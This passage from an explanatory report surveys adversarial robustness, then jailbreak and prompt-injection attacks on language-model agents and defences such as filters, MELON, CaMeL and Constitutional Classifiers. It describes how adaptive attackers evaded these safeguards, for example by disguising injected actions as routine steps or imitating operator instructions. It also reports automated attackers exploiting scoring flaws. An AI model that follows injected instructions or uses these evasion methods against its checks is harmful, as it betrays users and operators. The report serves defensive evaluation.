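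Part of this gap arises because the ordinary classifiers often have better architectures. When Bunzel compared robust models only with ordinary ones of the same architecture, the average loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. These are rough estimates, because the ordinary scores came from published papers and collections of models, not from new tests under identical conditions. The loss has shrunk over time. The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024.

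For the appliance company, an eight-point loss in accuracy means 80 extra mistakes per 1,000 honest photographs, which could easily outweigh the benefit. Suppose every attack fools the ordinary classifier, while the robust one correctly classifies 60% of attacked photographs. The company would need to receive about 130 attacks for every 1,000 honest photographs before the robust classifier made fewer mistakes overall. Fewer attacks would justify using it if paying a fraudster cost much more than wrongly questioning an honest customer.

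Robust training also takes far more computing power. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) describe building the April 2024 model. Because a ten-step attack on the training pictures has to be prepared each time, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as usual. They trained the model on 300 million synthetic pictures, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

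Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether still more computing power would solve the problem by training models of different sizes on data of varying quantity and quality, then fitting curves to the results. The curves level off at about 90% robust accuracy. The researchers estimate that matching human performance would take around 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, and a better training method could change it, but it suggests that training larger models in the same way won't be enough.

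In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues found that people classified about 90% of the attacked pictures correctly, because the attack had changed roughly 10% of them so much that their original labels no longer fitted. Some of the apparent weakness of robust models is therefore a fault in the test, but a model at 74% is still about 16 percentage points below human accuracy.

### Attackers who ignore the pixel limit

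Researchers chose limits on pixel changes because such limits are easy to measure and should leave the correct answer unchanged. Croce and colleagues describe resistance to small pixel changes as necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, a 2021 critique, argues that the usual test is unrealistically strong. It reports that changes of 8 levels are so conspicuous that even simple detectors catch nearly all of AutoAttack's pictures. But this is only a static test, in which the attack takes no account of the detector. Athalye and colleagues found that one published detector failed even a static test, because it missed adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence.

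Training against faint changes to every pixel also gives only limited protection against other kinds of change, such as large changes to a few pixels. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) presents an attack that recolours only 50 of a picture's 50,176 pixels. It shows six pictures on which the new attack fooled an ImageNet classifier and two earlier attacks failed. Six illustrations cannot show how often the new attack does better, but they show that a model can look safer than it is until someone improves the attack.

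If a fraudster sticks a printed pattern on an oven, the pattern's appearance in a photograph depends on the distance, angle and lighting. He can prepare for this by averaging the gradient over many simulated views, much as Athalye and colleagues did to break random defences. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes this technique, which accounts for noise, distortion and changes such as rotation. But according to the review, testing defences with AutoAttack, which alters pixels directly, has become an "unwritten rule".

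A limit of 8 brightness levels does not describe what the fraudster or someone disguising malicious software can do. The fraudster has less control over individual pixels, but he can make the pattern as bright as he likes. Someone disguising malicious software can add any amount of harmless material to a file, as long as the program still runs.

The appliance company could get more relevant evidence by asking a few employees to spend a day making intact ovens look damaged. They could use dirt, marker pens, bad lighting and photo-editing software, and submit the photographs as a customer would. If 30 of their 200 photographs got past the classifier, the attack success rate would be 15%. A skilled fraudster might do better, but the test would at least cover the tricks an ordinary customer could try.

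## Experiments on use: jailbreaks and prompt injection

A fraudster who targets the appliance company's mail assistant has no equivalent of the pixel limit. He can rewrite his whole email, and the attack still works if the assistant issues the refund. But text is harder to search than a photograph, because changing one word can shift a model's behaviour a lot or not at all. The gradient is therefore a poor guide to which words to change, and the best attacks on language models mostly work by trial and error.

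### Finding words that work

Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences against four kinds of attacker. Each kind works in a loop, proposing text, scoring the defended system's response, and using the most promising attempts to write new ones.

- The gradient attacker calculates which replacement tokens would push the model towards the desired output. The researchers found this method unreliable and used it on only one defence.
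- The reinforcement learning attacker is a language model that gets five tries per session and sees the system's response and a score after each. Training then makes its more successful wording more likely.
- The search attacker asks one language model to rewrite the best earlier attempts and another to mark the results from 1 to 10. It may send up to 800 queries per task.
- The human attackers were more than 500 people in an online competition with $20,000 in prizes.

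For each defence, the researchers chose the attacks they expected to work best and mostly kept the benchmark that its developers had used. The success rates therefore show whether each defence failed, but they can't be used to rank the 12 defences. The researchers also checked the successes by hand, because automated attackers sometimes learn to exploit flaws in the scoring; one got a high score just by repeating a phrase many times.

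### Instructions in the prompt

The cheapest defence is to add instructions to the prompt. Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which mark or repeat the trusted text, both work this way. The contrast in the opening section, between success rates as low as 1% for static attacks and above 95% for adaptive ones, depends heavily on the model behind the defence. The table gives the attack success rate on 80 tasks from AgentDojo, with the static rate before the search rate:

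| Model | No added defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 21% / 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% / 100% | 28% / 99% | 25% / 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% / 96% | 1% / 99% | 4% / 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% / 75% | 0% / 47% | 0% / 69% |

The 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama that its developers had already trained to resist injections. Even without Spotlighting, the static attack succeeded only 5% of the time on that model. On Gemini, Spotlighting barely helped even against the static attack. Most of the apparent protection came from testing an old attack on a model already trained to resist such attacks.

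GPT-5 Mini is the exception. Spotlighting cut the search attacker's success rate on it from 75% to 47%. This is a real improvement, but the rate is still too high to trust the model with a mailbox. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger budget would raise the rate but did not test this.

Many successful injections presented the malicious action as a necessary step in carrying out the user's request. Repeating the request does not help against these injections, because the model already treats the action as part of the request.

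RPO defends against jailbreaks with a protective instruction found by automated search rather than written by a person. A reinforcement learning attack still succeeded on 98% of harmful requests, and a gradient-based attack succeeded on 96%.

### Training on known attacks

Developers can also train the model itself on examples of attacks. StruQ and MetaSecAlign teach a model to keep following the user's request when the data it reads contains other instructions. Circuit Breakers is meant to stop jailbreaks. It is the safeguard that retraining on harmless data quickly defeated in open-weight models.

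All three defences failed. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, but the search attacker reached 96%. The reinforcement learning attacker succeeded on every harmful request against Circuit Breakers and in every case it tried against StruQ, often by imitating instructions from the system's operator. Nasr and colleagues compare this to image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks also failed to protect against new ones.

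Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, attacked a smaller version of MetaSecAlign, with 8 billion parameters, and showed how much the result depends on the attacker's skill. The table gives the average success rate of a single attempt across 13 benchmarks:

| Attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 4% to 7% |
| Three search methods | 11% to 21% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 5% |
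| An earlier improved version of reinforcement learning | 48% |
| PISmith | 87% |

Standard reinforcement learning failed because almost none of the attacking model's early attempts succeeded. With so few successes to learn from, the model ended up repeating a handful of phrases. PISmith rewards variety while successes are rare and gives each success more weight in training. A developer who had tried only the standard method could have honestly reported that attacks succeeded 5% of the time in an adaptive test.

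The attacker was a small model, with 4 billion parameters, trained on only 100 examples from one of the benchmarks. It worked on the other 12 benchmarks without further training. Given ten attempts at each task, it nearly always succeeded.

### Filters and hidden checks

A company can put a separate filter in front of its model instead of changing the model. Nasr and colleagues tested four such filters on AgentDojo, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model. The search attacker succeeded on 90% of tasks against Protect AI's detector and Google's Model Armor, 94% against PromptGuard and 71% against PIGuard.

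The filters also interfered with legitimate tasks. With no filter and no attack, the agent completed 74% of its tasks. With either Protect AI or PIGuard it completed 39%, so PIGuard's better result against attacks came with a large drop in completed tasks. The successful injections often read like routine office notices about logging a change or confirming a list of participants, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also stop many real notices.

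Filters that look for known phrases have a similar weakness. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, tested an open-source filter of this kind on three outside benchmarks. It caught about 92% of the attacks that openly told the model to ignore its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of the subtler injections.

Two other defences rely on a secret kept from the attacker. One of them, Data Sentinel, asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the word, it is probably following instructions in the text instead. The reinforcement learning attacker got past this check every time by redefining the task so that the model could repeat the word and still do what the attacker wanted.

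MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request in the second run with a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent tries the same action both times, the user's request can't be the reason, so MELON attributes the action to the tool output. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attacker succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about the second run. An attacker who knew how MELON worked succeeded 95% of the time by writing instructions that took effect only in the first run.

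Combining several filters could make attacks harder, since an attacker would have to fool them all, and Munirathinam offers some early support for this. One detector caught 19 of 20 attacks, but none once the attacker knew how it scored words. In another test, a group of detectors caught all 20 attacks designed to evade one of its members, though none of those attacks was designed to evade the whole group. Nasr and colleagues say that adding more filters does not solve the problem, although their detailed results cover only one filter at a time.

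### People against machines

The human competitors beat every defence they faced. On the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both people and the search attacker tried, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search attacker succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because hundreds of people could try each challenge and the search attacker had only one run. Three people tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two scored lower than the search attacker.

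Most human attempts failed. On Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning, 11.1% of submissions succeeded without a defence and 0.4% succeeded against MELON. A drop that large would matter to a company that could see the failed attempts accumulate. But on one version of GPT-5, attacks succeeded slightly more often against MELON than without a defence (2.4% against 1.9%). With PromptGuard in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate rose from 9.3% to 23.8%.

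Adding a filter is unlikely to make a model easier to fool, so these rates probably also reflect who was attacking and how much practice they had. Competitors could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it handled their text, which a customer writing to the appliance company cannot do.

### Agents that browse the web

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan and colleagues, 2025) found similar weaknesses in eight defences for agents that read untrusted content. According to Munirathinam, adaptive attacks got past each defence more than half the time.

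Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, studied agents that click through websites for their users. They placed pop-ups on copies of ten real sites. Each pop-up asked the agent to do something ordinary, such as signing in again. Its button led to an attacker's page or started a download, but the screenshot did not show the destination. An attack succeeded if the agent downloaded the file, typed into the fake sign-in page or granted a permission before the defence intervened.

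Some agents received only the screenshot, while others also received a list of the page's buttons and links. The adaptive attacker knew how each defence worked and could test up to ten versions of a pop-up. The attacker succeeded about 92% of the time against both kinds of agent, averaged over the defences.

That average says little about adaptive attacks, because the original pop-ups already succeeded 89% to 92% of the time with no defence, and most of the defences made almost no difference to them. Adaptation mattered only for the few defences that had appeared to help:

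| Defence | Type of agent | Fixed pop-ups | Adapted pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | Screenshot and page elements | 16% | 81% |
| SnapGuard | Screenshot only | 24% | 78% |
| DeAction | Screenshot and page elements | 70% | 74% |
| DeAction | Screenshot only | 61% | 88% |
| In-context examples | Screenshot only | 37% | 70% |

SnapGuard's good initial result was partly accidental. Nearly all its alarms came from a check of the page's visual complexity, and plain borders on many of the fixed pages triggered that check. DeAction checks whether each action fits the user's task, which is closer to what a defence should do. It was best at refusing to grant permissions, but for agents that received the page elements, it also raised alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages.

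The agents ran on an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, and stronger models might detect more of the pop-ups. But the pop-ups that worked on this model also worked on two larger models, with 12 and 30 billion parameters, between 84% and 95% of the time on average.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained one detector, WARD, on their attack pages. It stopped every attack in the fixed set, but its false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1% to 39% for one kind of agent and to 77% for the other. It had apparently learned to flag pop-ups in general. They did not report an adaptive attack on the retrained detector, so it may still miss attacks designed to evade it.

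### Why false alarms matter so much

As with backdoor scanners, most of a filter's alarms can be false if attacks are rare. Suppose the appliance company receives 100,000 messages, 0.1% of them hostile. A filter that catches 95% of hostile messages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would flag 95 hostile messages and 999 harmless ones.

| | Messages | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 100 | 95 |
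| Harmless | 99,900 | 999 |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,094 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are real attacks. The rest are ordinary complaints, so staff who check the alarms may start approving flagged messages without reading them carefully. If the company blocks flagged messages automatically, it stops 95 attacks but turns away 999 honest customers, and five attacks still get through.

The company could make the filter less sensitive. If the filter then flagged only 0.1% of harmless messages and still caught 95% of hostile ones, about half the messages it flagged would be hostile. In practice, a less sensitive filter also misses more attacks.

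It may be better to make each alarm less disruptive. The company could let the assistant answer a flagged message but require a person to approve any refund. It could also send flagged messages to a slower, more accurate filter, so that the first filter's mistakes use some extra computing time instead of driving away a customer.

The 95% catch rate also applies only to an attacker who gives up after one try. If each new message had an independent 5% chance of getting through, a fraudster who sent 20 would have a 64% chance of at least one success, and a higher chance if he learned from his failures.

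### PromptArmor

Some developers report that their defences do withstand attacks. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary language model to check incoming data for injected instructions. If the model finds one, it copies it out, and a simple program deletes that text before the agent reads the data. The agent can then finish the user's task instead of abandoning it.

With GPT-4.1 as the guard, the success rate of AgentDojo's static attacks fell from 55% to zero. The guard missed 0.13% of contaminated items and wrongly flagged 0.56% of clean ones. At those rates, only about 15% of its alarms would be correct if one message in 1,000 were hostile, though a false alarm does less harm when the system deletes a few words than when it rejects a whole message.

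The adaptive test was much weaker than those of Nasr and colleagues. Shi and colleagues used one existing tool, AgentVigil, which generates attack templates and refines them based on how often they succeed. They ran it against agents protected by PromptArmor, kept the five best templates and measured an attack success rate of 0.34%. The only guard model in this test was GPT-4.1, and they did not try human attackers, reinforcement learning or white-box attacks.

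The templates may not have been very good, since they succeeded only 37% of the time against an undefended agent, while templates that the same tool had developed on undefended agents succeeded 70% of the time. Nasr and colleagues did not attack PromptArmor themselves, but they cite it as an example of a defence whose developers tested it with a general attack method instead of one designed to break it.

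MELON's record is another reason for caution. In Shi and colleagues' static comparison, attacks succeeded against MELON only 3% of the time, but stronger attackers later broke it. PromptArmor's guard also has to read the attacker's text, so an attacker can try to mislead both the guard and the agent.

Yin and colleagues included PromptArmor among the defences they attacked with PISmith, using a 4-billion-parameter model as the target. They found that none of the defences both resisted the attack and kept the model useful. This is evidence against PromptArmor in that setting, but it doesn't show how well PromptArmor would do with a much stronger guard. Shi and colleagues found that larger guards were far better at spotting static attacks, so PromptArmor with a strong guard is promising, but it has not yet passed a demanding test.

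### Constitutional Classifiers

The best evidence that a defence can withstand attacks comes from work on jailbreaks in a narrow set of topics. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system that Anthropic built to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its developers wrote a "constitution", a list of what the model may and may not discuss, and used language models to generate training examples from it. They trained one classifier to check prompts and another to check answers as the model writes them.

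The paper's subtitle mentions thousands of hours of red teaming, in which people try to break the system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which presents Anthropic's next version, reports that the earlier system refused 0.38% of ordinary traffic and increased the computation needed by 23%.

Cunningham and colleagues first looked for new ways to break the old design. Some attackers scattered a harmful request through a long, innocent-looking prompt. Others had the model answer in disguised language that was hard to interpret for a classifier with no access to the prompt. This second attack is a practical version of the argument about codes that Glukhov and colleagues made in 2023.

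These attacks also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74% on a difficult science exam, but it scored 32% and 49% under two of the attacks. An attacker may therefore get an answer of little use, although the gap between the two lower scores suggests that someone could find an attack that reduces the model's capability less.

The new design reads the prompt and the answer together. To save money, it starts with a probe that reads the internal activity the model has already produced while writing. The probe sends about 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier, and the system decides whether to refuse based on the combined score of the probe and the classifier.

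Red-teamers tried to get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted a break as high-risk if one method answered more than five of the questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The table compares four systems that they tested, with computing cost relative to the old design:

| System | Attempts | High-risk breaks | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
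|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Red teamers found one high-risk break in the final system in about 1,736 hours of testing, and it took 30 hours to find. No method produced answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail. If the old design's 23% overhead still applies, the new system adds less than 1% to the cost of running the model.

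The evidence that cost fell is stronger than the evidence that security improved. Red-teamers found one high-risk break in 198,000 attempts on the final system. If it had been as easy to break as the old design, that many attempts would have produced about 3.7 on average, with roughly a 12% chance of one or none. The red-teamers' questions and rewards also changed between rounds, which makes the rounds harder to compare. The new design is probably at least as secure as the old one, but one break is too few to measure any improvement precisely.

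A system can pass red-teaming and still be vulnerable, as happened with the third system. Red-teamers in Anthropic's paid programme found no method that got it to answer all eight questions. Experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks, although doing so took substantial effort and automated tools.

These classifiers look for dangerous knowledge about weapons, so they would not protect the appliance company from fraudulent refunds. That focus is probably one reason they work as well as they do. Detailed instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever asks for them, but "please refund order 4471" may be a fair request or a fraud, and nobody can tell which from the words alone. Refusing a few borderline chemistry questions also does Anthropic less harm than ignoring customers would do to a shop.

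### Does an unlimited budget exaggerate the risk?

Nasr and colleagues were testing the defences rather than the attackers' effort, so their results matter even if few real attackers have Google's computers or 500 helpers, as a developer whose defence has failed an adaptive test might object. An attacker's resources can also grow after a company has installed a defence, so a test that assumes a weak attacker may soon be out of date.

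The attacks did not need enormous budgets, which weakens the objection. The search attacker's successful attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro took a median of 13 queries without a defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. The highest median for any pairing of model and defence was 110, for MELON on GPT-5 Mini. These medians leave out the tasks on which the attacker failed, so they understate the effort somewhat, but most of the defences barely slowed the attacker. The pop-ups that fooled web agents took no more than ten rounds.

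The attackers' access to information was arguably less realistic than their budgets. The search attacker could see how confident a filter was that its message was hostile, whereas a fraudster writing to the appliance company would learn only whether he got his refund. But several of these filters are free to download, so if the company used one of them, he could test messages on his own copy and send only those that passed.

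A company should use adaptive tests to decide how much to rely on a defence, but not to forecast how many real attacks will succeed. A 95% success rate in the laboratory does not mean that 95% of hostile emails will work, since most senders will not search for an attack that beats the defence. Nasr and colleagues recommend keeping filters as part of a wider defence because filters stop some careless or unskilled attackers.

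The effort needed for a first break is also a poor guide to how much effort later attackers will need. A defence that takes an expert thirty hours to break would protect a $50 refund very well if every fraudster had to repeat that work. But if the first one posts a reusable method online, others can copy it in minutes until the company finds out and blocks it.

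## Experiments on designs that limit what a deceived model can do

Filters and training do not reliably stop a determined attacker from deceiving the appliance company's mail assistant, so the company also has to limit what a deceived assistant can do. David C, a technical director at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued for this approach in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025.

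### Why the database fix does not carry over

Suppose the company's website asks for a surname and pastes whatever the visitor types into a command that searches the order database. If the visitor types a fragment of SQL, the language of database commands, the database may run it, an attack called SQL injection. According to David C, it peaked around 2010 and is now rare, largely because of a fix called the parameterised query. With this fix, the website sends the database a command with a blank where the surname belongs. The database works out the command's structure before filling in the blank, so it treats anything the visitor typed as a surname.

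The fix works because SQL has a strict grammar, which lets the database separate commands from data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) points out that natural language has no such grammar. A language model reads the company's instructions and the customer's email as one sequence of tokens. Markers such as Spotlighting's are also tokens, so nothing forces the model to treat the email only as data.

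David C compares prompt injection to a "confused deputy" attack, in which a less privileged user tricks a more privileged program into acting for them. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and doubts that anyone will fully fix them. His argument explains why developers can't guarantee that a model will ignore injected instructions, but it doesn't show how often models must fail.

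He recommends safeguards in ordinary software that limit what the system can do, whatever the model outputs. One simple rule, which he takes from an online discussion, is that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges. For example, while handling a customer's email, the assistant could look up only that customer's orders.

### One request, step by step

CaMeL, presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), is the best-known design of this kind. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff et al., 2026) describes how it works. Suppose an employee of the appliance company types, "Send the repair schedule to the address Bob gave in his last message."

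1. A planning model reads only the employee's request. It writes a short program that fetches Bob's message, extracts an address, fetches the schedule and sends it.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and fetches Bob's message. The planning model never sees the message.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the message and returns an email address. If the message contains an injection, this model may return the attacker's address, but it can't send anything or change the program.
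4. The software labels every value with its source and with who may read it. The address carries a label showing that it came from Bob's message.
5. Before the software sends the email, it runs a policy, which is a few lines of code that check the action and the labels. If the policy accepts only recipients from a trusted source, it blocks this email.

The policy blocks the email in this example even if Bob's message is genuine, because it checks where the address came from, not whether it is correct. To send it, the employee could type the address herself, or the company could let her approve an exception.

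The design guarantees that untrusted text cannot add an action to the program. It also stops untrusted values from reaching sensitive actions, as long as the labels and policies are right. But if the employee pastes part of a stranger's email into her request, CaMeL treats the pasted text as trusted.

CaMeL also doesn't try to prevent attacks that only change text. If the employee asks for a summary of Bob's message, an injection can make the summary false. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Debenedetti and colleagues also found ways to leak private information indirectly, for example through errors that an attacker triggers.

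### How much work still gets done

Researchers usually use AgentDojo to measure how much less useful these designs make an agent. *AgentDojo* (2024) describes 97 realistic tasks in office work, banking, travel and team chat, and combines them with injections to make 629 security tests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that ordinary code checks the outcome, such as whether the agent sent an email or transferred money, so no language model has to judge success.

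According to Narisetty and colleagues, an agent using OpenAI's o3 model completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it. No injection succeeded within CaMeL's threat model. The protected agent used about 2.8 times as many tokens, so it cost more to run.

The result depends on the model and the policies. When Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, the agent completed only 49 of the 97 tasks, even without an attack. The policies blocked at least 17 legitimate tasks. In another 22, the program didn't do what the user wanted, which a better planning model might fix. The researchers didn't report how many tasks the same model would have completed without CaMeL.

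AgentDojo also suits designs that plan ahead. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks required the agent to change its plan because of something it learned partway through. They built a benchmark of 60 tasks that all require this. For example, a checkout page may tell the agent to log in first, and the agent must do so to finish the purchase. The table shows results with GPT-4o as the agent's model. The attack success rate is the share of 560 tests in which the attacker achieved their goal, averaged across the benchmark's three settings.

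| Defence | What it does | Tasks completed without attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53% | 38% |
| Tool Filter | Chooses the permitted tools at the start | 8% | 4% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the program at the start | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | Checks each action against rules and updates them | 7% | 2% |
| DRIFT | Plans ahead but can approve changes | 30% | 1% |

CaMeL's perfect security score means little here because the agent completed no tasks. However, Li and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that a fixed program handles badly, and they told agents not to ask the user for confirmation. The result shows that CaMeL is unsuitable for such tasks, but it doesn't show how much of a company's work they make up. The attacks were also static, so the low attack success rates against Progent and DRIFT may not hold if attackers adapt.

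Agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen are an even harder case, because the planner can't know in advance what will appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write separate branches for the situations it expected, such as a cookie notice covering the page. Its programs averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo. On 109 tasks chosen for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the protected agent completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% when given five attempts at each.

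The attacker could not add new actions but could still influence which branch the agent took. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and the agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. They also tried checking the page's code and asking a second model to confirm what was on the screen, but attacks got past both checks. It is hard to write a policy for an agent that works by clicking on a screen, because "click at this point on the screen" might do anything, while "send this email to Bob" has a clear meaning.

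### Narrower agents

An agent that handles only a few kinds of task can use a simpler design. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six such designs. All six follow the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

| Pattern | How it works | What the agent gives up | What an attacker can still do |
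|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Requests that the developer did not foresee | Trigger an action on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its actions before reading untrusted text | Changing the plan because of what it reads | Change the content of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Tasks that don't split up by document | Get a document misclassified |
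| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another without tools reads untrusted text | Letting the planner see that text | Corrupt the extracted information |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that controls the tools and the other models | Steps that depend on surprises | Corrupt the data that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message before the model writes the final answer | Answers that reflect the user's exact words | Influence the step before the deletion |

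CaMeL uses the "code, then execute" design. It works for the employee's request, but not for a customer's email that asks for a refund, because that email is both the request and the untrusted text. The company could handle these emails with an action selector, in which the model would choose between "send order status", "send warranty terms" and "open a refund claim", and ordinary software would do the rest. Customers with unusual problems would have to wait for a person.

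Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support the patterns with ten case studies, which are reasoned examples rather than measurements. The cases explain what each pattern rules out, but they don't show how many real requests it would handle.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a quicker check for developers. It lists three properties of an agent:

- it processes untrusted inputs
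- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Meta says an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session until developers can reliably detect prompt injection. The appliance company's assistant has all three. If it read only trusted senders' emails, it would be useless for customer service. Without access to orders, it could explain the warranty but not find a missing delivery. It could also read any sender's email and look up orders but only draft replies, leaving an employee to check and send them.

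An agent can sometimes switch between combinations. For instance, it could search the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens the company's files.

In *New prompt injection papers* (simonw, 2025), the software developer Simon Willison welcomed the rule. His earlier warning about a "lethal trifecta" covered only the theft of private data, whereas Meta's rule also covers harmful actions. But in an addition to the post, he objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can cause harm even without access to private data. Suppose the company had an agent that read strangers' emails and posted on the company's public page. An injection could make it announce a false product recall, although the agent would have only two of the three properties.

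Meta says that satisfying the rule is not enough to make an agent secure, and developers should still give the agent as few privileges as possible. The rule is therefore more useful for ruling out dangerous designs than for showing that a design is safe.

### Who writes the rules and who approves the exceptions

These designs don't have to recognise an attack, but *AutoDojo* (2026) notes that they need a clear specification of what the agent is supposed to do. Somebody has to write it and keep it up to date. Nikolaou and colleagues count 28 policies for CaMeL on AgentDojo's four simulated settings, and a real company would probably have more tools and exceptions.

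Some rules also concern a series of actions, but CaMeL's policies apply to one action at a time. The appliance company, for example, might require the assistant to check an order before it opens a refund claim. Nikolaou and colleagues built an extension that checks the whole program before it runs. It caught all seven of the unsafe programs they wrote for a security analyst's assistant, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. They chose the seven rules because they are hard to write as CaMeL policies, so the test doesn't show how often this gap matters.

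Progent reduces the work by having a language model write and update the rules, but an attacker can try to deceive that model too. Narisetty and colleagues tested this on part of AgentDojo, using a small open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. Progent cut the average attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. When they disguised the malicious action as a routine step to win the rule-writing model's approval, the rate was 2.6%. Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under the standard attack from 45% to 27%.

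This is weak evidence that Progent can withstand an adaptive attacker. Narisetty and colleagues used a single handwritten attack and acknowledge that its disguise may have made the agent less likely to follow the instruction. Their company also builds security tools based on this approach. They note that most tests of these designs have used static attacks, as did most tests of the filters that later failed.

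When a policy blocks a legitimate action, the system usually asks a person to approve it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions. Even a careful employee could miss private data hidden in a reply as invisible characters. If the assistant requested 300 approvals a day and each took a minute to check properly, the checks would take five hours. An employee with only one hour would have 12 seconds for each.

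A company can require fewer approvals by reserving them for actions that could do serious harm or are hard to reverse. To do this, it has to decide which mistakes it can accept, and that decision may change as the assistant gets new tools.

Most of the evidence that these designs have been adopted is advice. The NCSC and Meta recommend limiting what agents can do, and OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises security teams to keep an agent's tasks within permitted bounds. The idea has spread beyond research papers, but these guides don't show how many products enforce such limits.

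### What a deceived model is worth to an attacker

The value of these designs depends on how much an attacker can still gain after deceiving the model. If the appliance company's assistant could read every order and issue any refund, one successful injection could expose the whole customer database or cost thousands of dollars. The attacker could gain far less if the assistant could only open a claim, and ordinary software checked that the order belonged to the sender, that it had no previous refund and that the new refund was at most $50.

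A fraudster with 20 real orders could then take no more than $1,000, even if he deceived the model every time. He could get the same amount by lying about 20 broken appliances to an employee who followed the same rules. A better injection would gain him nothing more unless he also found a flaw in the software. David C also recommends watching for failed actions, which may reveal an attack early.

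For narrow tasks like this, limits on actions help the defender more than any of the filters that Nasr and colleagues broke. They help much less when an agent has to browse unfamiliar websites or change its plans, because limits strict enough to stop an attacker also stop much of the work. They also don't protect a manager who asks for a summary of the day's complaints, gets a false one and bases a decision on it.

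## Expert red teaming and public competitions: how much effort a break takes

Skilled testers with enough time break almost every AI system they attack, so a buyer comparing two systems usually learns more from how much effort a break took than from whether one happened. A bored customer might spend ten minutes trying to trick the appliance company's assistant, but only someone who expected a large reward would spend a week. Testers measure this effort in hours, attempts or money.

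### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 advanced AI systems since the government set it up in 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) says its experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested. With these jailbreaks, the systems gave forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

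AISI compared how long it took to find jailbreaks for biological misuse requests in two systems released six months apart. An expert took 10 minutes to break the first and over 7 hours to break the second, roughly a 40-fold increase. AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop an attack like the second one. It credits the progress to better safety training, extra monitoring of conversations (including Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers) and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

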